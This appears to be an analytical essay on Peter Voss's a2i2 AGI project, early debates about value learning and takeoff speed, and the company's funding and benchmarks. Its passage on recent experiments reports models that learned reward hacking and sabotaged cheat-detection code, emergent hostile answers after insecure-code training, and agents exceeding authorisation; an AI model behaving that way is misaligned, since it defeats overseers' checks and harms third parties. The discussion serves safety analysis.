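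Another participant, Robin Lee Powell, attacked Hibbard's plan by suggesting that an AI which wanted people to be happy would find their pleasure centres and leave them switched on. Hibbard replied by distinguishing pleasure from long-term life satisfaction, which people recognise in those who are active, have love in their lives and do meaningful work. He asked why an AI that understood people as well as Powell did would do something Powell could see they would not want. Powell answered that he cared about what people said they wanted, while the AI cared only about making them happy.

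Six years later, in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) admitted that his plan had a serious flaw, though not the one Yudkowsky had described. He wrote that the AI would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He considered the smiley-face argument moot after this admission.

In the smiley-face example, the AI has learned the wrong measure. In the case Hibbard admitted, it recognises satisfaction perfectly but can change the people whose satisfaction it measures. Better recognition would not prevent this. Similarly, a school can raise its exam results by turning away weak pupils. The results are accurate, but they no longer show what parents wanted to know. This objection to rewarding an AI for human happiness is close to what Powell had said in 2006. It is stronger than the smiley-face objection because it applies even if Hibbard was right about what an intelligent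 machine would understand.

### How the objection applies to Voss's engine

Voss's engine would face the same problem whenever its trainers used rewards to teach it an aim. If all the positive objects in a training maze happen to be red, the engine may learn to look for red things, and its trainers will see it reliably find its rewards. In a new maze where the positive objects are blue and some of the dangerous ones are red, it would then head for the dangerous red objects.

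Voss wanted his engine to learn all the time, an advantage here over the network in the tank story, which stopped learning when its training ended. After a few bad experiences the engine would begin to avoid red objects, and it might explore until it found the blue ones. This works well in a maze, where a mistake does little harm and the program keeps supplying correct feedback. Outside the simulation, nothing has a positive or negative value attached to it. Yudkowsky made this point about photographs, which don't come with labels showing how to classify them. The designers of Voss's maze effectively labeled its objects, so success there would show that the engine could pursue a given goal, but not that it could learn which goals its trainers had in mind.

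Voss might have answered that his engine's concepts would be grounded. He wanted it to examine things through several senses, so that each could provide context for the others. A system that recognized happy people by their faces, voices, movements and conversation would be harder to satisfy with a tiny picture than one that recognized only the shape of a smile. More kinds of evidence would rule out many proxies, but not all, and Hibbard's plan of 2001 had already combined faces, voices and body language. Grounding also connects a concept to something real without ensuring that it is what the trainer meant. The network in the story had learned from what it saw, but it had learned to recognize clouds instead of tanks.

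A better answer is that the engine's design might let people inspect what it has learned. Yudkowsky's warning applied to trainers who do not understand how their AI is classifying the examples. Voss lists features that a designed system could have, including labels on its nodes and links and the ability to go back over its decisions. If the Army's researchers had used such a system, they might have found the mistake before taking it outside. To use invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 1, the stored pattern for "tank" might accept any value from 0.1 to 0.9 for the length of a straight edge, but only values from 0.20 to 0.35 for brightness. A programmer who saw this would realise that the system was relying more on the light than on the tank.

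That would be very useful, and it doesn't require a complete theory of Friendliness. But Voss listed these as things an AGI design could include, and reported no test of his programmers using them to find a wrong aim. Two features with familiar names are easy to read, but a network that had organised itself around a million stored features would be much harder, particularly if the concept were "what my trainer wants". The programmers would also have to recognise a proxy, and they might have overlooked the same thing when they chose the training examples.

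Voss expected better reasoning to improve conduct. It might let the engine notice that its trainers had never meant to reward redness, but the engine would still need to care about what they meant.

### Recent experiments with language models

Researchers still disagree about whether a reinforcement learner can be taught to care about people. *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* responds to prominent AI researchers who expect future systems to learn mostly by reinforcement and think they know in outline how to make such systems care about human welfare. It accepts the prediction but strongly disputes that the problem is solved.

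Experiments on large language models provide some evidence on this question, showing that training can affect far more than the behaviour the trainers reward. These models learn by back-propagation from huge amounts of text, so they are a different kind of system from Voss's engine, and the results apply to it only by analogy.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o further training on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not warn the user. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, for instance that AIs should enslave humans, whereas the original model never did. In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model trained on those examples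 learned to write the same kind of code but did not develop the wider problem.

This gives some support to the idea of raising a machine, because a narrow set of lessons changed the model's general behaviour. But the researchers had trained it only to write bad code, and the lessons did not spell out the wider change. The control suggests that a model may learn something about what sort of assistant would behave this way, based on both the behaviour and the apparent reason for it. Even the badly affected model answered most of the questions acceptably, so a trainer who asked only a few might have noticed nothing.

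Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reinforcement learning more directly in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating would earn the reward. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways they had not rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

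The researchers then tried to correct the model with ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in similar tests but continued to misbehave on tasks where it acted more independently. More varied safety training worked better, as did telling the model during the original training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. With that instruction, the model still learned to cheat, but the misbehaviour no longer spread to other tasks.

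## Whether mistakes could be corrected along the way

The Anthropic researchers whose model learned to cheat tried one correction, found that it only partly worked, and tried others. They had time for this because the model did not change while they studied it. The build-first position depends on builders having the same chance to notice a fault, find its cause and repair it before the system does serious harm or becomes able to resist the repair. Voss's prototype easily met this condition because it ran on one PC in simulated worlds. But he expected a later version to redesign itself, and it is much less clear that such a version would meet the condition.

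### Two phases of self-improvement

In his 2002 essay, Voss divided the self-improvement of a seed AI into two phases. In the first, programmers code the basic skills that let the system acquire a large amount of specific knowledge. In the second, the system understands its own design well enough to improve it deliberately.

As long as people design the system, learning changes what is in the network but not the code. If the engine learns something wrong, the programmers can change the code or the training, run it again and compare the results. Much of what they learn this way should still be useful once the system redesigns itself, such as which lessons tend to mislead it and how to build good diagnostic tools.

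Other lessons depend on parts that the system may later replace. Suppose the programmers discover that the engine confuses two of its operator's commands whenever its noise tolerance rises above 0.2. They cap the setting at 0.2 and the confusion stops. Later the system invents a better way of matching patterns, which has no noise tolerance setting. The cap no longer limits anything, and the programmers have to test the new method from the beginning. A system that understands its own design may also understand how the programmers test it, so they would learn less from its good behaviour in a test than they used to.

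Voss expected an engineered system to be modular and well documented, with built-in debugging aids. He also wanted the AGI to have its own design specifications and to read its own nodes, links and settings as input, which he called "full introspection". Programmers need these features to find faults, but the system also needs them to redesign itself, so making it easy to correct at first could bring the second phase sooner.

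His preference for real-time learning causes a difficulty even before then. He told Intel's interviewer that large language models are "read-only", because new information does not change the model itself, and he considers this a fundamental limitation. But this is an advantage for anyone who has to test a model, because the version people use is the same one that passed the test. A system that keeps learning could pass a test and later learn something that would make it fail.

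The two phases may overlap, which would help Voss's case. His engine could already tune some of its own settings. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term "recursive self-improvement" to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it. If the AI's share rises gradually, programmers can check the results of each increase before allowing the next, if they have time. What they learned from the previous version will then be only slightly out of date.

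### Takeoff speed as the point of dispute

Goertzel saw takeoff speed as the key disagreement. In the May 2003 message that Hibbard quoted, Goertzel wrote that people who considered a hard takeoff reasonably likely were counting on a radical insight into AI design and on self-improvement going well in one particular system. A soft takeoff would leave room for government regulation, careful peer review and other obvious safeguards. He himself predicted a "semi-hard takeoff", which he did not find very reassuring.

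Hibbard expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away, and thought years or even decades more would pass before machine intelligence began to increase very quickly. He thought difficult technical problems would remain after the first signs of real machine intelligence, and that a machine would need long experience to learn the fine value judgements that people call wisdom. He argued that a superintelligent machine might learn faster than a person but also need more experience, just as higher animals generally take longer to mature than lower ones. The comparison is weak because many copies of a program can gather experience at once and share it, which no animal can do.

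He did not think a slow takeoff would be safe by itself. He considered an unsafe outcome almost certain without regulation, and he wanted designers to have to satisfy government inspectors that their systems were safe. But he thought regulation would be counterproductive while nobody had built anything close to real intelligence, so he did not want it to start yet. People could therefore agree with Hibbard about the speed and still not trust builders to use the extra time well.

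In his reply to Hibbard, Schoon wanted to prepare for the worst case, an ascent too fast for anyone to control. He wrote that the situation would by then be "out of human hands" and that regulations could not help. A recent textbook from CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, likewise concludes that safety measures would have to work from the start in a fast takeoff.

### Growth during a 13-week repair

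Suppose a team needs 13 weeks to find and fix a fault. If the system's capability doubles at a steady rate, it grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(repair time ÷ doubling time)

| Capability doubles every | Doublings in 13 weeks | Growth during the repair |
|---|---|---|
| year | 0.25 | about 1.2 times |
| 13 weeks | 1 | 2 times |
| month | 3 | 8 times |
| week | 13 | 8,192 times |

Suppose a repair takes 13 weeks. If capability doubles every year, the system is only about 1.2 times as capable when the repair is ready, so it is much the same system that the team diagnosed. If capability doubles every week, the system is 8,192 times as capable by then, and the repair may no longer fit it. To keep growth down to 1.2 times in that case, the team would have to finish the whole job in 42 hours.

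The calculation assumes steady doubling and a single measure of capability, and neither assumption is realistic. Growth may come in bursts, or stop when a project runs out of hardware or ideas. Voss wrote that there was no known function for measuring general intelligence on a single scale, so "8,192 times as capable" has no definite meaning outside the example. A system might become a far better programmer while learning almost nothing new about people. The system's abilities to hide a fault, resist a change and do damage matter most to a repair team, and these may grow faster or slower than its other abilities.

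It is also hard to say when a takeoff begins. *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?* argues that the "seed" will probably be an existing organisation made up of people and machines. It gives Google as an example and says that, if the takeoff is dated from the company's founding, Google had already been improving itself for 15 years with little sign of advanced machine intelligence.

Yudkowsky's argument did not require weekly doubling. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he wrote that a takeoff would probably be fast by human standards if it happened at all, but that one lasting two years would be fast enough for his case. He based this on the number of sequential steps a 2 GHz processor can perform, about 10¹⁵ in a week and 10¹⁹ in a century, and considered even that whole range narrow.

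Two years contain eight periods of 13 weeks, so a team that handled one fault at a time could repair eight. That is much better than having a single chance, but Yudkowsky thought the chances might run out early. In what he considered the default case, researchers with shallow insight build an AI that starts to improve itself haphazardly. Its changes are improvements overall, but some may shift its values. Eventually it becomes intelligent enough to improve itself without such accidents, and after that its values never change. The team would have to repair any fault in those values before that point.

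### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Goertzel (2010) makes the fullest argument for expecting enough time to correct mistakes, in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He wrote it after several commenters on his blog told him that creating AGI without a proof of Friendliness was essentially the same as killing everyone. The "Scary Idea" was his name for the claim that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race.

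He rejected most of the four premises in the argument he had built for this claim. He found it reasonably plausible that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would be unfriendly to humans, though he was not convinced. He doubted that human values are so fragile that an AGI with roughly human values would quickly lose them, because those values have changed over time and taken many forms. He also doubted that a hard takeoff was fairly likely once AGI reached a certain level, or that such a takeoff would probably end badly unless the AGI had a provably Friendly design.

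Voss's view of hard takeoff matters most to whether people could correct mistakes. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but could not estimate the odds. He considered it very unlikely until some system had obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be somewhat gradual. If so, builders would get a warning and could safely study weaker systems before reaching that level.

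Goertzel planned to build early-stage AGIs such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and to study their ethics as well as their cognition. Researchers would develop a theory from these experiments, and humanity would then decide what to do. It might build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and keep dangerous technologies under control.

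This is a sensible way to learn about early-stage systems, but the warning might come late. A system as capable as a very intelligent human could presumably do AI research, so the theory would have to be ready by the time the warning came. Goertzel lists a pause as one option, but near the end of the same essay he writes that humanity will not voluntarily halt technological progress. If he is right, people may carry on despite the warning.

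Voss's case against provable safety creates another problem for the plan. He strongly suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing resources would have to be somewhat unpredictable. That is a good reason to doubt that anyone could prove such a system safe in advance, but it is also a reason to doubt that experiments with an artificial toddler would show how its much more capable successors would behave.

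### The replies

Goertzel was not alone in wanting a written argument for the Scary Idea. *What I would like the SIAI to publish*, a November 2010 post prompted by the essay, asked the Institute to compare the likelihood of gradual, controllable development with that of an intelligence explosion. It also asked whether "provably non-dangerous AGI" was feasible, and whether superhuman intelligence would be a serious danger without technologies such as advanced nanotechnology. The economist Robin Hanson, whom Goertzel had listed among informed people who rejected the Scary Idea, reproduced the premises on his blog in *Goertzel on Friendly AI*.

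In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012), Goertzel said the essay still reflected his basic opinion. Michael Anissimov, a long-time member of the Institute's staff, had told him he would write a systematic and rigorous argument, but had not yet done so. Goertzel would have welcomed a careful philosophical paper, even without mathematics. Muehlhauser, by then the Institute's executive director, replied that he had the same complaint about the missing write-up.

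Muehlhauser suggested discussing a newer paper from the Institute instead. It claimed that human-level AI would have a good chance of leading to vastly superhuman AI through an intelligence explosion, and that an uncontrolled explosion "could destroy everything we value". Goertzel mostly agreed with the paper but noted that it did not argue for the Scary Idea. So the two men agreed that a catastrophe was possible, but not on how likely one was if builders went ahead without a proof. Even a small chance would justify some research into preventing it, but the Institute needed a stronger claim to persuade people like Goertzel and Voss to stop building in the meantime.

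Goertzel also suggested in the dialogue that some mistakes might correct themselves. He doubted that a highly intelligent system would stay obsessed with a goal like turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so he thought real systems would be partly driven by other processes and might naturally drift away from such goals. He called this a strong intuition for which he had no rigorous argument. Muehlhauser thought the machine was unlikely to change its goal.

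Even if Goertzel was right about drift, drift would help builders only if it removed bad goals and left good ones alone. In 2002 he had worried that Novamente's idea of Friendliness might drift as the system changed itself. In 2012 he still hoped that a system allowed to interact with the world and revise its goals would not arrive at absurd ones. But a goal can harm humans without being absurd. He was still discussing the problem much later, in a debate with the podcaster Liron Shapira that includes parts headed "Alignment Is Just Good Parenting" and "Creating Stable Goals Under Self-Modification".

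### Where Voss stood

Voss and Goertzel both wanted to start with a limited system, teach it, and learn from what it did. Schoon named them together as opponents of Yudkowsky's view, which is probably the best evidence that they were on the same side.

Voss may not have shared Goertzel's view of takeoff. His 2002 essay gives no speed for the second phase, and neither Schoon nor Goertzel attributes one to him in the 2003 messages. *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?* credits him with explaining "one possible cause of slow progress", but he could have explained this without predicting that progress would be slow. In the Intel interview, he describes the work of his company's AGI division as getting "closer and closer to human level AI". That suggests a gradual approach to human level, but it doesn't indicate how fast a system would improve afterwards.

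Parts of his essay would even fit a hard takeoff. Voss believed that general intelligence consists of a limited number of basic components, that the solution would seem "rather obvious in retrospect", and that finding it depended on choosing a few critical options correctly. This view is close to the radical insight that Goertzel associated with the hard-takeoff camp. Voss also wrote that a seed AI could bootstrap its intelligence "to ever higher levels".

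On the other hand, Voss expected a human-level system to need very substantial computing resources, which could hold it back. He seems to have become more optimistic about this, because he told Intel's interviewer that his systems needed only "a tiny, tiny fraction" of the data, computing power and energy that current approaches use. He was talking about efficiency and did not mention takeoff. But if he is right, a hardware shortage would do less to slow a system that had begun to improve itself.

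If Voss expected a soft takeoff, he could reasonably postpone much of the safety work, though he would still have needed a plan to do it later. Goertzel's plan included a point at which people would decide whether to continue, but Voss's development path had no such point. If Voss expected a hard takeoff, he could not rely on correcting the system along the way and must have had some other reason for confidence, most likely his belief that better reasoning leads to better conduct.

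### Evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues (September 2026) judge that the feedback loops in AI research are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration. Such a loop exists when better AI helps researchers to make AI better still. Suppose that researchers improve an AI by 10%, the improved AI helps them to find a further gain half as large, and each later gain is again half the one before. Simply adding these up gives

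10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20%

The loop doubles the original gain and then fades out. If each gain were instead a tenth larger than the last (10, 11, 12.1 and so on), the total would keep growing until something such as hardware ran out. Forethought counts both cases as recursive self-improvement, even when the gains "quickly fizzle", so evidence that AI helps with AI research does not by itself mean a hard takeoff has begun.

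The judgement of Cunningham and colleagues supports Voss's approach for now, because it suggests that builders can still study one version before a much more capable one arrives. But they were describing conditions in September 2026. Better AI could strengthen the loop, and growth might become self-sustaining while builders still rely on habits they formed when it was slow.

In several incidents during the same year, OpenAI's AI agents went beyond what the company had authorised. OpenAI discovered the problems through use and introduced new safeguards, much as someone on Voss's side would predict. But by then the agents had affected systems belonging to other people.

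The agents did this without any takeoff, so a slow pace does not guarantee that builders will find a fault before it hurts someone. People can usually recover from a break-in, though, and the builders can prevent the next one. The Institute worried mostly about errors that nobody could recover from, and the incidents of 2026 were not like that. They are good evidence that builders learn from use, but much weaker evidence that builders would learn in time if the first serious error were one nobody could recover from.

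OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) asks for a safety case before major training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that something is safe enough for a particular purpose. Builders can get much of the evidence from experiments on existing systems, and they don't need a complete theory of Friendliness before they build anything. But they do have to make their case before they take the next large step. Hibbard's government inspections would have required something similar.

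In Voss's plan, a safety case would fit naturally just before the system began to change its own code. The programmers could let an isolated copy redesign one component. They could then plant faults in that component, measure how long the faults took to find and repair, and compare that time with how quickly the copy was changing. If repairs took 13 weeks and the copy produced a new design every week, the programmers would have good reason not to let the system redesign itself.

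## Self-funding and what the company produced

Building a system in stages and testing each one takes years of funding. Voss had sold his share of a listed software company before he founded a2i2, so he could begin without convincing a grant committee that general intelligence was possible. He probably paid for much of the early work himself, though he wanted outside funding from the start.

### Who paid, and who worked there

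In his founding notice of December 2001, Voss asked for staff, partners and investors and offered details of his business plan on request. Neither this notice nor the company's later recruitment notices name an outside investor, so "self-funded" is a reasonable description of how a2i2 began. The notices don't include the amount Voss had put in.

The staff also helped pay for the project. When Voss advertised for one or two more people in December 2002, he offered mainly equity and "satisfaction", plus a little cash. Someone who gives up $50,000 a year in salary for shares is in effect investing $50,000 a year. This makes a founder's money last longer, but it restricts hiring to people who believe in the project and can afford to work for little.

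It is unclear how many people worked at a2i2. In April 2005 Adaptive AI wanted a chief technical officer to hire and manage up to 20 or 30 engineers and scientists, but this was only a plan. Lifeboat Foundation's *Justin Corwin* describes one employee from the years after that, a programmer and "AI psychologist" who worked mainly on the cognitive side of the system's behaviour. The job continued after the company ended, and about half of Voss's present team of 12 are AI psychologists, who design lessons and tests for the system.

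### Shane Legg's part in the project

Shane Legg was probably the best-known person to work on the project. He co-wrote part of the 2002 essay with Voss and seems to have been an employee at the time. Stackforce's *Shane Legg*, an unofficial copy of his employment history, lists him as a senior software engineer at "Adaptive intelligence inc." in Wellington, New Zealand, from January to October 2002.

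Voss gave his company that name in December 2001 and changed it within two weeks. The founding notice also allowed people to work remotely, and the essay came out while Legg held the job, so the match is very likely right, but it is an inference. Internet-in-a-Box's *Shane Legg*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, quotes a 2017 news story that calls Adaptive Intelligence a "big data firm". This doesn't sound like a2i2, whose prototype ran on one PC, though the journalist may have been guessing from the name.

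Legg's job title suggests that he wrote code, but it is not known which parts of the engine he worked on. He left after less than a year, began a doctorate in 2003 and co-founded DeepMind several years later. DeepMind's success is not much evidence for a2i2's design, because DeepMind's best-known systems learned by back-propagation, which Voss thought unsuitable for an AGI.

### What independence allowed, and what it cost

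Voss's 2002 essay explains why he could expect little support from the rest of the field. In what he called a caricature, he applied four successive filters, each removing 80% of the remaining AI researchers. This left only 0.16% pursuing AGI with sound ideas, or 16 people in a field of 10,000.

Only one of the filters, the preference for narrow projects, is directly about money. Voss thought people chose such projects partly because the results came sooner. Removing that filter would leave 80 people instead of 16. Keeping it but removing the doubts about general intelligence and human-level AI would leave 400. By Voss's rough figures, disbelief kept many more people away than funding did.

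But he thought the two were connected, since an unfashionable subject gets little money and attracts few newcomers. In his 2005 lecture, Voss blamed AI's poor reputation on the field's early promises. About fifty years earlier, researchers had expected to solve the problem in five or ten years, and after they failed, AI became "basically a swear word".

Voss was using his own money, so he could ignore all this. He could spend years on animal-level abilities that no customer wanted, without having to match the best specialised program on any task, which would have been difficult for an academic with a three-year grant.

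But sceptical funders are also useful because they ask for results. a2i2 had no grant-giver to object when it kept its algorithms secret and described its three planned tests without publishing scores. Outsiders had very little by which to judge the engine.

Independence was also unlikely to last, because scaling the engine to human level would be expensive. Voss hoped the much cheaper prototypes would prove the idea and lead to practical products along the way. The plan would eventually need customers or large investors, and Voss knew customers could be a problem.

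### From the first engine to the "Narrow AI Trap"

Voss warned in the same essay that even projects with a sound idea of general intelligence could lose focus, because commercial considerations sometimes "hijack a project's direction". His first defence was a clear path to human-level intelligence, to keep the larger aim in view. His second was to put commercial performance on a separate development track, so that the researchers could build rough prototypes without having to make them fast or reliable enough to sell.

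The company finished its first-generation engine in 2008 and launched SmartAction to sell services based on it. Some accounts date SmartAction to 2009, probably because its first product, which automated telephone calls for businesses, came out that January. Danaylov describes the service as running on an AGI engine. Voss was more modest about what callers would notice, telling Faggella that people hate getting a computer when they ring a company but would "hate it less" with his system.

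The separation between research and sales did not last. Voss said that selling the technology had helped validate his approach, but had also turned the company's attention entirely to particular customers' problems. "Our AGI research was essentially halted," he said in a statement carried by Futurism.

He gave Faggella a simple reason for this. Coding human knowledge into a system by hand is always a quicker and cheaper way to get good results than making the system learn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that programmers need 10 weeks to write the rules for each new customer. A more general engine would take 200 weeks to develop, and after that it could learn each customer's business in 2 weeks. For n customers, the two methods cost the same when

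10n = 200 + 2n

which gives n = 25. With 5 customers, the rules take 50 weeks of work and the general engine takes 210. With 100 customers, the rules take 1,000 weeks and the engine only 400. The general method is much better for a company that survives long enough to get there, but a company with five customers and a payroll will write the rules. The calculation also assumes that the developers know the engine will work after 200 weeks, and nobody could promise Voss that.

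Voss ran SmartAction until 2013. Early in 2014 he formed AGI Innovations as a separate laboratory, trying again to keep research apart from sales. It announced $4 million in funding and began a 30-month project to build a new engine that would combine a deep understanding of language with grounding in perception. Spread over 30 months, $4 million is about $133,000 a month, enough to pay roughly 13 people $10,000 each. Faggella reports that Voss used the success of the telephone business to finance the laboratory, but it is not clear whether the $4 million came from that business or from outside investors.

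Under a later chief executive, Kyle Johnson, SmartAction announced a funding round led by two existing investors, TVC Capital and Staley Capital, with support from ORIX Corporation USA. The round brought total investment in SmartAction to $38 million, according to Dallas Innovates' *Fort Worth Conversational AI Platform SmartAction Secures Funding*. That is more than nine times what AGI Innovations had announced, though SmartAction raised it over a longer period, and much of it may have come after Voss left. Capacity, another customer-service company, bought SmartAction in 2024.

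AGI Innovations produced a personal assistant called Aigo, which the Lifeboat Foundation dates to 2017. It could hold a conversation, remember what a user had told it and learn from the exchange. By about 2019 the team also had a dedicated AGI prototype that, according to Voss, gave several impressive demonstrations. The company soon returned to call centres, and its programmers added many hand-written rules for language, logic and business to make the product reliable. In *The Secret is Out*, Voss calls this stepping into "the Narrow AI Trap (with eyes wide open)".

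The same thing happened twice, about a decade apart, even though Voss had described the danger before either occasion. He had correctly identified a pressure that a small company could not resist for long, and the weakness of the two defences he proposed in 2002 is a likelier explanation than poor judgement.

The sales kept the work going. Voss says the commercial version has brought in more than $100 million in enterprise revenue, but he doesn't say which years or companies this covers. The figure is for revenue rather than profit, so it doesn't show how much was left for research. Most of his current team have worked on the project for eight years or more, which would have been unlikely without some steady income.

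### The test of August 2023

The company published its most detailed results in the paper that Voss wrote with Mlađan Jovanović of Singidunum University in Belgrade. To test how well a system could learn new facts from conversation and answer questions about them, they gave Aigo 419 short statements in ordinary English and then asked it 737 questions. Some statements corrected earlier ones. For example, they told Aigo that Tina wants a dog and a cat, and then that she wants only a cat. Aigo started with a few thousand general concepts, such as "person", "animal" and "red".

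They gave the same test to two large language models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, and counted an answer as correct if it was relevant, grammatical and based on the right information. Aigo scored 88.89%, Claude 2 35.33% and GPT-4 less than 1%.

Some of this gap probably comes from how much text each model could take in at once. The version of GPT-4 they used had a limit of 8,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. If each statement takes about 12 tokens and each question about 10, the test comes to

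419 × 12 + 737 × 10 = 12,398 tokens

before the model has answered anything. GPT-4 would have lost many of the facts before it reached the questions about them. Claude 2 had room for 100,000 tokens, so this doesn't explain its poor score, and Aigo may well have been better than Claude 2 at keeping track of changing facts.

Two of the scores don't match any whole number of correct answers out of 737. The reported 88.89% falls between the scores for 655 correct answers (88.87%) and 656 (89.01%), and Claude 2's score falls between those for 260 (35.28%) and 261 (35.41%). Voss and Jovanović may have given partial credit or left out some questions. An outside examiner would have asked about the discrepancy, though it is far too small to affect the ranking.

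They recommend that an external party who understands the system should ideally design the benchmarks, because developers are tempted to test what their system can do instead of what it ought to be able to do. But the company ran this test itself, and the test closely matched what Aigo was built for. The result is good evidence that Aigo could store and update simple facts in 2023, but not that it was generally more intelligent than GPT-4, which could write programs and essays, tasks Aigo was never asked to attempt.

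Aigo keeps its knowledge in a graph, a network of linked items, which the company built to run in the computer's memory. The paper also reports that a million searches took Aigo 0.45 seconds, compared with about 12 and a half minutes for Neo4j, a widely used graph database. This speed is useful for a system that has to consult its whole memory during a conversation, but it doesn't show that the system understands the facts it retrieves.

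The paper also acknowledges that the system had lost two features central to the 2002 design. Early versions took in sight, sound and touch in a simulated world, but the 2023 version handled only language and no longer had low-level vector patterns built in. The roadmap begins by restoring both features, then proceeds through a "High School" level and a "Graduate" level to full AGI.

### The renewed AGI project in 2025 and 2026

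In late 2024 Voss moved the company back to AGI research. In *The Secret is Out*, written a little over a year later, he claims that the system has reached roughly the language and reasoning ability of a child of three or four. He says the work took less than ten person-years, with no spending on cloud computing for training. The team was then working towards the level of a five-year-old.

Voss says the company checks each stage with its own benchmarks and standard cognitive tests, but he gives no scores, so a reader can't tell which of a four-year-old's abilities the system has. Children of that age can follow a story, guess what someone else believes and explain why they are cross, but a program might fail at all of these and still do well on vocabulary and simple deductions.

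Voss thinks that about 50 more people could finish the job in 18 to 24 months. Together with the existing 12, they would put in 93 to 124 person-years of work, at least nine times what he says it took to reach the level of a small child. He thinks the remaining problems are engineering problems that more people can solve, not fundamental ones.

His earlier estimates are a reason for caution. He told Faggella that near-human AGI might have uses in the market in 18 months or three years, though he did not settle on either. AGI Innovations already existed then, so the conversation took place several years before the 2019 prototype. He now says the obstacle is the size of his team, and he is looking for a strategic partner. An investor could test his forecast by funding the work, but if the project were late again, Voss could still say it needed more people.

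The project was still under way in February 2026, when FUTO's *Beyond LLMs* (2026) advertised a talk by Voss and described Aigo as "now being upgraded" to human-level general intelligence.

Independent results would help a great deal here. ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation, tests whether AI systems can work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzles and games. The tests require little stored knowledge, so they come close to measuring what Voss means by general intelligence. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 13 models from nine developers between 7 October and 20 November 2026, and Aigo is not among them. Aigo may be missing because nobody entered it, so its absence doesn't mean it would have done badly. Voss and Jovanović had argued that existing benchmarks do not suit an early AGI because they demand specialised skills or wide knowledge. That objection applies much less to these puzzles than to an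 exam in law or medicine.

The same list raises another problem for Voss. He maintains that statistical systems such as large language models lack abilities that real intelligence requires, above all the ability to learn new things as they go. Yet OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, in which a system has to explore unfamiliar games and work out the aim for itself. Voss could reply that a model may solve a game without keeping anything it learned, which would be a real limitation. But the claim that these systems cannot deal with novelty is harder to defend, and his own system has no comparable public result.

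### What the company's work can reveal about safety

If people learn about safety mainly by building, a company that has been building for more than twenty years should have safety findings to report. Neither the 2002 essay nor the 2023 paper, which covers the design, the training and the benchmarks, contains any. In his 2005 lecture, Voss said he was "very keen to put something together" to prepare for AGI, and that a group had already started to think about it with him. The reading list printed with the lecture includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper on existential risks, so Voss knew the argument that advanced technology might end the human race. But he did not describe any experiment on the engine that addressed this risk.

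The company must have learned something about reliability, because a business will not keep paying for a telephone system that gives its customers wrong answers. Its programmers presumably had ways to find and correct mistakes. Some of what they learned might be useful to other developers, but only if the company published it.

A more basic difficulty is that the dispute with the Singularity Institute was about much more capable systems. Voss told his 2005 audience that once an AGI was "ready to learn" from books unaided, it would also be able to improve itself. He said it would probably become a very good programmer "very quickly" and would "improve dramatically" after that. This sounds closer to a hard takeoff than anything in his 2002 essay, although he didn't say whether he meant days or years. By his own account, the company's system still needs people to teach it and cannot yet study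 unaided.

Yudkowsky would not have expected a call-centre program to resist correction or to cause a catastrophe, and Voss would not have expected it either. In terms of probability,

P(no catastrophe | Yudkowsky is right) ≈ P(no catastrophe | Voss is right) ≈ 1

and an outcome that both views predict equally well cannot favour one over the other. The company's clean record therefore does not count for Voss, and its lack of safety findings does not count much against him. Its systems may simply never have been able to do anything from which he could have learned about the larger danger.

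Voss founded a2i2 to build AGI but twice put AGI research aside because customers wanted something else. A builder who plans to work on safety once the system is more capable will face similar pressure, and by then the system will be much more valuable. Safety work would probably fare worse than AGI research did, since AGI at least promised the company a product. A founder who pays for everything himself can afford to wait, but Voss needed outside money well before his system reached that stage, and he is looking for it again.

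His present plan includes a condition that his 2002 plan lacked. In *The Secret is Out*, he writes that the company will release its technology publicly only once it has fully validated "transparent, safe, reliable learning and cognition". He doesn't explain what would count as validation or who would judge it. He also plans to start exclusive partnerships with leading companies for commercial use as the system gets close to learning on its own. As he describes it, the condition applies to the public release, so partners might use the system before the company has met it.
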